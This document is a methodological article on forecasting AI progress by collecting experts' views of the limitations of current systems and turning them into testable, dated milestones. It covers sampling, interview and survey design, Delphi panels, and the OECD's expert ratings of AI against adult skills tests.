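# Eliciting expert judgments of AI limitations and turning them into forecasting milestones

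## What it means to forecast from limitations

Forecasting from limitations means predicting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by starting from what current systems do badly. A forecaster asks people who build or study AI where it fails, restates each failure as a capability that would remove it, picks a test for that capability, and asks when a system will pass. Most people who have tried to forecast AI instead named a distant goal, usually a machine that could do any job a person can, and asked experts when it would be reached.

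The case for starting from the failures of current systems is that experts know more about them than about the route to human-level AI. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021, also published as a book chapter in 2024), Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that asking machine-learning researchers directly for the milestones on the way to human-level AI "does not draw on their expertise". Asking them about the limits of the methods they use every day does. A researcher who trains image classifiers has watched them fail thousands of times and can describe those failures in detail. She has never watched anyone arrive at human-level AI, so her work has given her no chance to correct her ideas about how to get there. Similarly, a psychologist can name human capacities that machines seem to lack without knowing how an engineer would supply them.

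The contrast is weaker when the distant goal is automating the expert's own job. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers which milestones or evidence would considerably change their views on the automation of AI research. Participants mentioned coding ability most often. One wanted to see 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. Participants could give usable answers like this because they write code for a living. But several cited the length of task an AI can complete, a measure that the nonprofit METR had formalised about five months earlier, so some answers may owe more to recent reading than to experience at work.

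### From a complaint to a dated forecast

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for drawing judgments from people with relevant knowledge and recording them in comparable form. Interviews and surveys are its most common forms in forecasting, according to the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020). The first step here is to collect perceived limitations, which are things an expert says current AI systems cannot do, or do unreliably, whether or not a test has confirmed this. The expert may be wrong or a few months out of date.

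Experts whom Cremer interviewed in 2019 and early 2020 named mathematical reasoning among the limitations of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies most current AI. In an appendix, Cremer and Whittlestone restated this limitation as a capability that a system might one day have, "the ability to develop, identify and search mathematical proofs" and to follow logical deduction. A milestone in the full sense is a stated capability or result whose arrival someone can observe and date. This capability does not yet qualify, because two people could study the same system and disagree about whether it follows logical deduction.

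A test leaves less room for disagreement. One candidate is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which secondary-school students write proofs. Forecasters would still have to agree on whether the system gets the same amount of time as the students, whether a person may first translate the problems into a formal language, and who marks the proofs. Resolution criteria are the rules, written in advance, that settle such questions and so determine whether a forecast event has happened.

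With a test and rules in place, people can put probabilities on dates. In a 2022 tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) answered a set of questions that included one on the Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The complaint came from the interviews and the forecast from the tournament, which were separate projects that this example joins after the fact.

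The choice of test matters because turning a complaint into a numerical measure usually loses part of it. Instead of the Olympiad, a forecaster could have used a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. FrontierMath, for instance, consists of extremely hard mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check, which makes scoring quick and leaves little to argue about. But the original complaint was about proofs, and a checker that tests only final answers doesn't assess them.

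### The distant goal and its several definitions

The final milestone in many of these exercises is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across economically relevant tasks. Definitions share this core, but each group of researchers sets the threshold differently.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, adapted that wording into a deliberately stricter definition, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) put the same definition to 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*,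 used a lower threshold of more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, with the median paid worker as the comparison. Cremer and Whittlestone required only the level of an average adult on the cognitive measures that such tasks require.

These are different events and could happen years apart. A system with no body might meet Cremer and Whittlestone's definition even though it could not fix a pipe. A system that did most jobs well but cost more than the people doing them would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but not the one used by Grace and her co-authors. A date for "HLMI" therefore means little unless we know which definition the respondents were given. As of 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues knew of no metric for progress toward any goal of this kind, which is one reason to forecast something smaller.

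### Why ask about limitations

Knowing a subject does not make a person good at predicting when it will advance. Cremer and Whittlestone criticized the AI surveys of their day for asking ambiguous questions and for polling people with no training in quantitative forecasting. Giving the job to trained forecasters does not obviously solve the problem either. Across four AI benchmarks and contests in the 2022 tournament, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that then occurred, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. Subject knowledge seems to have helped, but not nearly enough. Starting from limitations at least separates describing what AI systems fail at, which researchers know about, from predicting when those failures will be overcome, which can be left to someone else or to a trend line.

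It also gives the people estimating dates a better target. Gruetzemacher and colleagues judged that most earlier attempts to forecast AI had gone poorly, and suggested that vague targets might be to blame. The exception they noted was chess, where Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made a successful forecast in the 1995 first edition of their textbook. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They could do this because chess already had a rating scale that everyone accepted. Short-range forecasts on named benchmarks can also be accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although the same forecasters underestimated the result on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage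 points. These examples support using measurable targets, but none of the targets came from interviews about limitations, so the examples don't show whether experts' complaints are a good source of targets.

A second reason to forecast from limitations is that it can help show why experts disagree. Individual answers to the survey by Grace, Salvatier and their co-authors ranged from high confidence in HLMI within a decade to a 10% chance of it by the end of the century. Suppose two researchers hold those two views. They might disagree about whether neural networks can learn to plan, or they might agree about that but disagree about whether an AI needs to plan. Either disagreement could produce the same survey answers. Cremer and Whittlestone write that surveys of this sort "cannot tell us why experts disagree or what would change their minds". Once both researchers have named the limitations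 they take seriously, they can see where they disagree, and somebody can design an experiment that bears on it.

A government office has limited attention and needs to know what to watch, but a median date of 2060 gives it nothing to do in the meantime. Projects that track AI performance follow many indicators without systematically trying to work out which matter most. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated an alternative with election manipulation. They proposed interviewing people who run online influence campaigns and asking which technological limitations still hold them back. Such a person might reply that targets drop out of a conversation once they notice they are talking to a bot. An official would then know to monitor progress in conversational language, and could start before the manipulation gets cheaper. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that the relevant expert can be someone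 who keeps running into the limitation in their own work.

Surveys of AI researchers have long included concrete milestones. Grace, Salvatier and their co-authors, for example, wrote a list of thirty-two narrow ones and asked respondents to date them. They developed their questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers, so their method is closer to asking about limitations than it first appears. When the survey itself asks openly about limitations, however, respondents can add items the organisers had never thought of.

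### What can go wrong

Noticing that a system lacks a capability doesn't establish that a task requires it, and people are often wrong about which capabilities a task requires. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his own forecasts, which were more bullish than most. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027. In December 2024, the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem of that kind until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He wrote that part of his mistake was expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having genuinely new insights. In this method's terms,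 he had added an extra milestone that barely delayed the systems.

Mistakes in the other direction are harder to spot. Experts can report only the failures they have seen, and some failures will not appear until systems are more capable, so a list of today's limitations is likely to leave out later obstacles. It may also include things that are not obstacles. For example, the list from the 2019–2020 interviews includes conscious perception (the ability to experience the world from a first-person perspective), but nobody has shown that any paid work depends on it.

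Some interviewees took the limitations as signs that deep learning lacked an essential insight, while others thought that more data and computing power would close many of the gaps. If the first group is right, each limitation is something like a missing part, and it makes sense to watch for each one separately. If the second group is right, many of the limitations have the same cause and may disappear more or less together, in which case a list of separate milestones will exaggerate how much work remains.

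A gap can also close without the larger goal coming nearer. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026; by September 2026 the score was 94%. Yet he found no large effect of AI on economic output or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Anyone who had treated hard mathematics as the last barrier before an economic upheaval would have predicted the upheaval too early. The lack of a large economic effect is weaker evidence about HLMI itself, because firms can take years to adopt a new capability, and a machine could be close to matching people at most work before the statistics changed. But it does show that a capability and the outcome people fear from it need separate forecasts.

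Cremer and Whittlestone conceded much of this. They wrote that a wrong picture of which milestones matter could waste resources or draw attention away from something more important. A warning is useful only if some time passes between the milestone and what follows it. They also worried that AI developers might use a good list of obstacles as a research plan, which would speed up the progress the list was meant to warn about. But they argued that researchers already rely on unstated assumptions about the field whenever they choose one project over another. Without a structured procedure, policy would rest on individual scholars' ad hoc estimates, which Cremer and Whittlestone expected to be wrong more often. That is plausible, but they had no trial results to support it.

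### The method as Cremer and Whittlestone proposed it

Cremer and Whittlestone's procedure starts from an event that somebody already cares about, such as HLMI or cheap election manipulation, and has three steps. First, the organisers ask experts to identify milestones toward the event, ideally in interviews followed by a wider survey to check which milestones are broadly accepted. Next, experts map the dependencies, drawing an arrow from one milestone to another wherever they think progress on the first allows progress on the second. Finally, they pick out the milestones that many others depend on, along with any bottleneck that blocks the way to an important one. Cremer and Whittlestone called these milestones canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. They presented the method as a prototype. For their HLMI illustration, they took the limitations from the 25 interviews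 and drew the arrows themselves, without the group of experts the method calls for, and they described the resulting map as "far from definitive". The three steps do not include dates. They suggested that prediction platforms could later collect forecasts of progress toward the canaries, and that the only way to learn how accurate the method is would be to run it and compare its predictions with later results in AI research.

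## Choosing whom to ask, and by interview or survey

A list of limitations can contain only what the people interviewed have noticed. A developmental psychologist knows what a two-year-old understands about a cup near the edge of a table, and may notice that a machine lacks this understanding. If the organisers invite only engineers, they will probably never hear about this limitation.

Cremer's interviews suggest that the limitations experts name depend partly on their field. Interviewees who were pessimistic about deep learning often drew on what they knew of animal intelligence, so a sample of engineers alone would probably have raised fewer objections of that sort. For milestones toward HLMI, Cremer and Whittlestone wanted to consult not only computer scientists but also philosophers, developmental psychologists, evolutionary biologists and specialists in animal cognition, partly because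 these other experts know the order in which abilities develop in animals. Machines may not follow that order, since chess programs beat grandmasters long before any program could reliably tell a cat from a dog. Even so, experts from several fields can point out limitations that one field may miss. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AI forecasting draws on too few disciplines, and suggest adding cognitive scientists and historians of technology.

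### Who Cremer interviewed

Cremer used stratified sampling to find her 25 interviewees, dividing the possible experts by discipline, rank and sector (academia or industry) and recruiting from each group. Eight worked in machine learning and seven were computer scientists specialising in AI. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two computational neuroscientists, two mathematicians and an engineer. The interviewees included seven professors and three PhD candidates, because she wanted both senior and junior people.

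Within each group she used purposive sampling, which means choosing people for what they are likely to know. She looked for researchers who had given a relevant talk, written on the subject or worked for an organisation trying to build or study HLMI, and she preferred those who were nearby or already familiar with the idea of HLMI. Most participants lived in London, Oxford, Cambridge, San Francisco or Berkeley. Cremer also reported a bias toward white men, who made up 23 of the 25. Several women declined her invitation, and no men did.

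For a list of limitations, the preference for people familiar with HLMI may matter as much as the demographic bias. People who have spoken publicly about advanced AI have usually heard the standard arguments about it and may repeat them. A roboticist in Shenzhen who doesn't take HLMI seriously, but who deals every day with grippers that drop things, had little chance of being asked. The sample also includes few people from each discipline. There are only two neuroscientists, so one person's favorite theory makes up half of the input from neuroscience.

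### Collecting arguments and counting them

Cremer wanted to collect a variety of arguments rather than measure how common each one was, and purposive sampling suits that aim. If 3% of experts would mention a certain limitation when interviewed, 25 interviews with randomly chosen experts would have about a 47% chance (0.97²⁵) of missing it. An organiser who knows which subfield's researchers worry about that limitation can interview them and hear about it in the first or second conversation.

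The same freedom to choose interviewees makes the counts nearly useless as measures of expert opinion. If five of 25 interviewees mention common sense, that partly reflects how many psychologists the organiser invited. Even a random sample of 25 would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Measuring how common a view is requires a sampling frame, a list of the whole population from which to draw people. No such list exists for AI experts. Pew Research Center noted that there is no definitive source on the makeup of this population, so it could not be certain that its expert survey represented every segment. Researchers use substitutes, such as the 100 most cited living authors in AI, who were one of the four groups polled for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress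 in AI (ESPAI), for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted people who had published at six venues. They reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. A frame based on publications like this leaves out most psychologists and any company engineer who doesn't publish.

A large number of replies does not make up for a low response rate. Suppose 15% of the people surveyed reply, and 60% of them accept some limitation as real. The true share would be 9% if all the non-respondents would have rejected it, and 94% if they would all have accepted it. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out takes evidence about the people who didn't reply. Grace and her co-authors looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry responded at 61% of the base rate, and those with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. The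 team found no sign that these differences had strongly skewed the answers.

Earlier surveys missed similar people. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations, compared with 2,741 for respondents, and had been in the field about two and a half years longer. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a survey of AI researchers' immigration preferences, also over-represented academics, and its authors said this skew appears to be common.

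Interest in the topic can also bias a sample. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a repeated survey of experts and superforecasters. It found that 28% of expert respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement some of whose members work on risks from AI, compared with 14% of the people invited. Giving those respondents less weight barely changed the overall results. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) estimated each researcher's chance of replying from field, publications, citations, academic age and prior engagement with AI, then gave more weight to respondents who had been less likely to reply.

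Weighting can correct a percentage, but it can't add a missing limitation to a list. For example, counting the engineers' replies three times won't reveal a problem that none of those replies mentioned.

The best time to reduce selection bias is before anyone answers. The ESPAI invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and the organisers offered $50 after a paid pilot group replied at a substantially higher rate than an unpaid one. A vague invitation does not guarantee a high response rate. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers also kept the topic out of their emails to machine-learning authors, and 6.2% of recipients ended up in the sample. Selection affects interviews too. The people who volunteered to be interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), on the use of human research in AI safety and ethics, were probably already well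 disposed toward such research. An email with "the limits of deep learning" in its subject line would likewise attract people who believe in those limits.

### Interviews, surveys, workshops and Delphi

| Format | Cost | Depth | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | About an hour per person, and more to transcribe and code | High: the interviewer can ask what a vague word means | Few people, and heavy influence from one interviewer |
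| Survey | Low per answer, but large totals for payments and outreach | Low: nobody can follow up | Low response, and questions that people read differently |
| Workshop | Travel, and a day of everyone's time at once | High where participants challenge one another | Junior people defer to senior ones |
| Delphi | Weeks of work for the organisers, and two or more replies from each participant | Moderate: people see others' reasons in summary | Participants leave, or drift toward the group's view |

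The cost of a survey is easy to underestimate. AI Impacts paid about 2,000 people $50 each for ESPAI, roughly $100,000 in total, according to the *FAQ* on its methodology. Surveys with smaller budgets can struggle to get enough responses. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, drew 53 responses despite extensive outreach, with very few in some subfields. Twenty-five good interviews might have been a better use of the same effort.

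The Delphi technique, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for forecasting, lets people respond to one another's arguments without meeting. Participants answer separately and anonymously, the organisers send back a summary of the answers, and participants answer again. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a version of it to write their research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress*. They invited 32 experts, and 15 answered four open questions about what the field should study and how. The facilitators merged duplicate answers, grouped the rest by theme and circulated the summary for comment. Participants then scored each research question and method from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility, and 12 of the 15 finished the process.

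One could run the same process on limitations, with an open first round and a second in which experts rate how serious each limitation is. A Policy Delphi, a variant designed to expose disagreement, may fit better, because one reason to ask about limitations is to learn why experts disagree. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used one with a deliberately mixed panel of 29 European AI experts. The researchers first tested their questions at a roundtable in Brussels, which is a good use for a workshop.

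People who leave between rounds can make a group look more agreeable than it is. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports repeated interviews about AI in museums, with a panel that shrank from 23 people in 2023 to 19 in 2026. The only two collection researchers left before the 2025 round, and one of them had been among the most resistant to AI. The group then appeared less resistant, which may be partly due to their absence. The same can happen in a Delphi on AI limitations if a sceptic loses interest and leaves after the first round. Organisers should compare the first-round answers of those who stayed with those of the people who left.

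### Interviews first, then a survey

Cremer and Whittlestone put semi-structured interviews, which have set core questions but leave room to follow up, before the wider survey. The order matters because a questionnaire can list only the options its writers know about. Pew ran its expert survey first, then conducted in-depth interviews with 30 people who had taken it. Interviewing afterwards is a good way to learn what respondents meant, but if a limitation first comes up in those interviews, it is too late to use the survey to count how many experts see it.

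Cremer's list had 40 limitations, which is a lot to ask one busy person to rate. The ESPAI organisers handled a similar problem by showing most questions to a random fraction of respondents. If 1,000 respondents each rated ten limitations, each limitation would get about 250 ratings. The questionnaire should also have a blank space for respondents to add limitations that the interviewees missed.

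If the survey goes only to machine-learning authors, they will be rating the psychologists' complaints, and a low score could mean either that a complaint is wrong or that it is unfamiliar to them. Separate results for each discipline and a "don't know" option would help to tell these apart. A high score shows that experts agree about a gap, but they could all be wrong that it is an obstacle to HLMI. When models improve within months, respondents in September may reject a limitation that was real in January, so the survey should follow the interviews within weeks and record the date of every answer.

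### People with access to the newest models

Asking researchers about the methods they use every day works best when those methods are the best available. By late 2026, the leading AI companies had stronger models than the ones they had released. An academic who works with public models may therefore describe a failure that company staff have already seen disappear. She also can't describe failures that appear only when a company runs an unreleased model for days on its own research.

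The people who could describe them are hard to recruit. Staff of top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited to LEAP but only 8% of respondents. Weighting raised their share to 16%, but weighting has the drawback described above when the goal is a list of limitations. Some who agree to talk may be unable to discuss unreleased work. Sarma and colleagues judged that the laboratories are best placed to track how far AI is automating their own research, but may be reluctant to share what they learn because of competition and worries about regulation or reputation.

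Losing these people probably also makes the list look more pessimistic. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews in which researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path ahead, while academics more often named fundamental obstacles. The company researchers aren't necessarily right. Some participants said these researchers had seen objections proved false first-hand, but others pointed out that believers choose to join these companies and that the companies have investors to impress.

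Former employees can partly substitute for current ones, and Field and colleagues included four former employees alongside seven current ones. Former employees' knowledge ages quickly, so it matters when they left. Outside evaluators, such as the staff of METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, test models professionally and may be freer to talk about types of failure. Interviewers can also ask current staff which published complaints they consider out of date, because a person who can't describe an unreleased model may still be willing to say that a question is no longer interesting.

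### A procedure for 20 to 30 interviews

1. Name the event of interest, then draw up a grid of disciplines and sectors that bear on it. For HLMI, a reasonable start is eight people who build or test the newest models, six academic machine-learning researchers, six psychologists or neuroscientists, and four philosophers or heavy users of AI. Avoid groups of one or two. If half the people in a discipline would mention some limitation, two interviews will miss it a quarter of the time, and four will miss it about 6% of the time.
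2. Send many more invitations than you need. Gruetzemacher and colleagues got 15 participants from 32 invitations, but Field and colleagues needed 182 to get 25. Keep the wording neutral, and record the discipline and employer of everyone who declines.
3. Ask each interviewee to recommend someone who would disagree with them, as Field and colleagues did. Fill some places from publications or conference programmes as well, or the sample will turn into a circle of acquaintances.
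4. After each interview, add any new limitations to a running list and note who raised them. Merge obvious duplicates as you go, because two names for one problem look like two discoveries.
5. From about the fifteenth interview, check whether the list is still growing. A rough guide is the Good–Turing estimate from statistics: divide the number of limitations that only one person has mentioned by the total number of mentions. If there have been 120 mentions and 12 limitations have come up once, the chance that the next mention will be new is about 10%. The formula assumes random sampling, so with a purposive sample it is only a prompt to look more closely.
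6. Stop when five interviews in a row, from at least three disciplines, have added nothing. If psychologists are still raising new problems and engineers aren't, interview more psychologists. If the money runs out first, publish how many new limitations the last five interviews produced. Cremer said that the interview format had constrained her sample size, and she called her 40 limitations a temporary best estimate.

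## Wording questions so that researchers answer from experience

Cremer interviewed 25 people about the limitations of deep learning as a route to HLMI. She spoke with each person one-on-one for 30 to 60 minutes, working from a written guide and adapting the questions to the interviewee. Her sample questions differ a good deal in how much they draw on experience.

One question was what the interviewee believed deep learning would never be able to do. People can answer this only from a theory of intelligence, not from experience, and the likely answers ("form abstract concepts", "understand causes") are so broad that almost no experiment could refute them. The question is still worth asking because it quickly reveals where someone stands, but it suits the end of an interview better than the beginning.

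Cremer also asked why nobody could yet automate the discussion sections of scientific papers, where researchers explain what their results mean and what might be wrong with them. This is a much better question because most of her interviewees must have written such sections, so they could recall the steps and point to the one where a machine would fail. The question assumes that machines can't do the job, which was a safe assumption in 2019. A language model will now write a discussion section on request, so an interviewer today would do better to ask what was wrong with the last one a model drafted.

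A third question was whether the interviewee saw limitations that others seemed not to notice. It gives people a reason to go beyond the standard arguments and mention things that are never published. It also encourages pet theories, so a sensible follow-up is to ask how the person noticed the problem.

Finally, Cremer asked whether success at image recognition shows that neural networks understand concepts. Two researchers could agree about every experiment on image recognition and still give opposite answers, because they mean different things by "concept". Cremer suspected that her interviewees used "abstraction" and "generalisation" in different senses. They also disagreed about what counts as deep learning.

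Some items on her final list are much easier to test than others. A student can demonstrate adversarial attacks on a laptop, but nobody knows how to test for conscious perception. She attributed this unevenness partly to her definition of HLMI, which let experts choose which cognitive skills to discuss. The wording of the questions probably contributed too.

### Questions that follow the person's field

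Cremer kept her questions within each person's expertise. She did not ask a philosopher about adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input meant to make a model get it wrong, or a machine-learning researcher about how children's thinking develops. Cremer and Whittlestone later advised organisers not to demand answers outside a participant's expertise.

A philosopher asked about adversarial attacks will probably have an answer, because he has read about them, perhaps in the same articles as the interviewer. His second-hand opinion will look just like expert judgment in a transcript.

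When questions are tailored to each researcher's field, the interviews no longer cover the same ground. If nobody asked a philosopher about adversarial attacks, readers can't infer anything from his not mentioning them. An organiser therefore has to record which questions each person received. A reasonable compromise is to ask everyone the same three or four core questions, followed by questions written for the person's field.

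Some experts have rarely used an AI system, let alone watched one fail. A developmental psychologist may be one of them, but she has spent years giving tasks to toddlers. The interviewer can ask her which of those tasks she would try first on a machine, and what a child who fails it typically does. She can then answer from her experience with children.

### Six techniques

A good first question is about a recent AI failure, preferably the last one the researcher saw. Researchers asked about AI's weaknesses in general tend to repeat a story they have told before, which may be three years old and which they may remember because it was odd. The latest failure is closer to a random pick from the failures they see at work. If it is trivial, the interviewer can ask about the one before.

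It helps to then ask which model failed, in which month, and whether it could search the web or run code. Cremer's interviews ended in early 2020, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3, so a complaint dated only "2020" could refer to a system from before or after a large jump in ability. People forget these details, but many can check their chat history.

The interviewer should also separate what the person saw from what they infer, because experts are more likely to be wrong about the cause of a failure than about the failure itself. One of Cremer's pessimists had a hunch that deep learning was going nowhere, and added that it worked well on well-defined tasks with plenty of labelled data. Anyone could have checked the remark about data at the time, but the hunch was a forecast. It helps to ask "What did the model produce?" first and "Why do you think it did that?" later, and to record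 the answers in separate columns.

Asking what people have done to fix a problem helps to separate real limitations from nuisances. A failure that disappeared when the researcher reworded her request was a nuisance, while one that persisted after a good team worked on it for three months belongs on the list of limitations. If nobody has tried to fix the problem, it is too early to tell which it is.

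A good interviewer also asks what result would change the person's mind, since the answer may need little change to become a milestone. When Field and colleagues interviewed people about automating AI research, a researcher at a large technology company named a benchmark of how well models evaluate research ideas. If scores rose even in areas the models hadn't trained on, the researcher might agree that an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself faster and faster) was getting closer. A PhD student wanted to see an AI propose a new approach to post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training, and verify that it worked at a scale of 30 billion. Someone who can't name such a result may be objecting on the basis of a definition, which no experiment will settle. Cremer suggested going further and having pessimists set tasks that would make them more optimistic if optimists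 could solve them with deep learning.

The last technique is to define terms without suggesting the answer. Field and colleagues needed a term for AI that automates AI research. An existing definition required systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Field and colleagues chose a broader definition, systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", so that participants could describe whatever future they had in mind. The broader definition was vague, since a good coding assistant arguably met it already.

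The rest of their interview guide was less neutral. Before asking about milestones, the interviewer brought up a published scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027, and suggested that AI research might feed back on itself. Milestones that people name after hearing this are partly a response to it. Most of the 14 core questions were about what participants expected or feared, which suited a study of risks but would be a poor way to collect limitations.

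Even the word "limitation" can be misunderstood, because in a machine-learning paper it often means a weakness of the study. A researcher asked "What are the limitations?" may therefore apologise for a small test set instead of describing what AI systems can't do. *REAL ML* (2022), a project to help machine-learning researchers recognise and describe the limitations of their own work, asked interview participants how they defined the word. Asking for a person's own definition before offering one takes a minute and avoids suggesting an answer.

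### Judging AI on a test for adults

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made its questions much more concrete by showing computer scientists the test questions from its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) and asking whether AI could answer them. The survey tests how well people aged 16 to 65 handle everyday reading and arithmetic. Experts who see the actual test questions don't have to guess what "reading" covers, and the organisers can reuse the same questions years later. The experts judged that AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021, according to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023).

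The 2016 round was a two-day meeting of 11 experts. The 2021 round, described in the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, was more structured. It also had 11 experts, six of whom had taken part before. They had two weeks to rate 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions online, choosing between 0% ("No, AI cannot do it"), 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% and "Don't know". Ten days later they met online for four hours to discuss the ratings. Each expert had a handout showing their own answers beside the group average. They could then revise their answers, but none did.

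The instructions tried to define what "AI can do it" meant. They asked experts to consider only techniques already covered in the research literature, and to imagine a team with $1 million and one year to adapt them. They also asked experts to imagine one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* reports that at least two-thirds of the experts with a definite view agreed on 48 of the 57 literacy questions. They reached that level of agreement on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, even after four more experts had joined. Five of the 15 experts gave average numeracy ratings of 20% or less, and four gave 80% or more.

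In one numeracy question, test-takers use a salesperson's travel log to work out how much she should be reimbursed for her last trip, multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a daily allowance. Some experts reasoned that a system trained on enough similar tables could do this, and gave a high rating. Others thought about a single system that would also have to read every map, graph and photograph in the test, and gave a low rating. Both groups may have been right about the technology, but they were judging different systems, even though the instructions specified which one to imagine.

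The experts were also more certain about numeracy, where they disagreed more. "Maybe" and "Don't know" made up 12% of the numeracy ratings, compared with 20% for literacy. This would be expected if each expert had settled on one reading of the task without realising there was another. The rating scale probably added to the problem, because it combined how capable the AI was with how confident the expert felt. It would have been better to ask about capability and confidence separately.

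The experts gave their lowest numeracy rating to a question that most adults find easy, counting bottles in a picture. Machines could count, but the packaging hid many of the bottles, and the image-recognition systems of the time could not make them out. Anyone who saw only the rating would have wrongly listed counting as a limitation. After experts in the 2016 round pointed out that human tests take many abilities for granted, the OECD added a follow-up for 2021 that asked experts who doubted AI could do a whole task to say which parts it could do. The same follow-up is worth using in any interview about limitations.

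### What happened when the OECD tightened its instructions

The OECD team then revised the instructions and discussed the changes with some of the experts at a second workshop. The new version described the skills behind the test more fully and gave nine example questions. Before rating anything, each expert also had to describe a system that could handle the whole test. In September 2022, four specialists in AI and mathematical reasoning rated the numeracy questions under the new instructions.

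Their ratings still diverged. One was very negative, another mostly positive, and two fell in between. In discussion, though, all four understood what the test covered and found the exercise clear, so the confusion about narrow and general systems had gone. They held almost the same view of the facts but differed over how to treat the year of preparation. Three expected a team to have a working system before the year was out, because research on mathematical reasoning was moving so fast. The fourth rated existing techniques, which could not yet do the test, but he agreed that AI would probably get there within a year.

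The OECD concluded that it should shorten the time allowed for preparing an AI system. This seems right, and applies to interviews too. "Can AI do this?" should refer to a system that somebody can run today, and what a team could build by next year should be a separate question.

It is hard to tell how much the new wording affected the ratings, because other differences could have affected them too. The four specialists knew more about mathematical AI than the original 11, and they answered nine months later, after Google had released Minerva, a language model tuned for quantitative problems. The overall result for numeracy hardly changed.

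In a third exercise, the OECD applied the revised instructions to 20 science questions from PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. Twelve experts from earlier rounds took part first, followed by 33 new ones who had no contact with one another. Together they gave AI an average of 61%.

### How far has your own subfield come?

In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post that he updated with new answers until 2017, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. This seems like a good model for asking researchers to answer from experience. He wanted them to consider the subfield as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise it is easy, in hindsight, to define a field by whatever turned out well.

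Most of the answers were low, with nine of the 15 usable entries in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) falling between 5% and 10%. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. By contrast, Boi Faltings said that solving constraint-satisfaction problems had already passed human level twenty years before.

Hanson used the answers to estimate the remaining time. If a field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years and continues at the same speed, the remaining time is *t*/*f* − *t*. If the field covered 5% in twenty years, this gives 400 − 20 = 380 years, compared with 180 years for 10% and 80 for 20%. The result depends heavily on small differences in *f*, and people probably can't tell 5% from 10% by feel.

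When researchers are asked how far their field has come towards human level, only half of the question draws on experience. A researcher with twenty years in a field remembers where it started and knows where it is now, but she can only guess how far away human level is. In 2016 Henry Kautz said that language had come 10% of the way, and that progress had sped up noticeably in the previous five years. At a constant 10% every twenty years, human-level language would have been about 180 years away. Six years later GPT-3.5 was doing well on college-level exams in psychology and political studies. The acceleration Kautz had witnessed was a much better clue than his percentage.

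The 2016 round of ESPAI included a reworded version of the question. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and said how long they had been there. They then considered where the area was when they started, where it was now, and where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at its tasks. From this, they estimated the fraction of the distance covered. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converted these answers into a median of 36 years from 2020, whereas the answers Hanson had collected gave 372 years.

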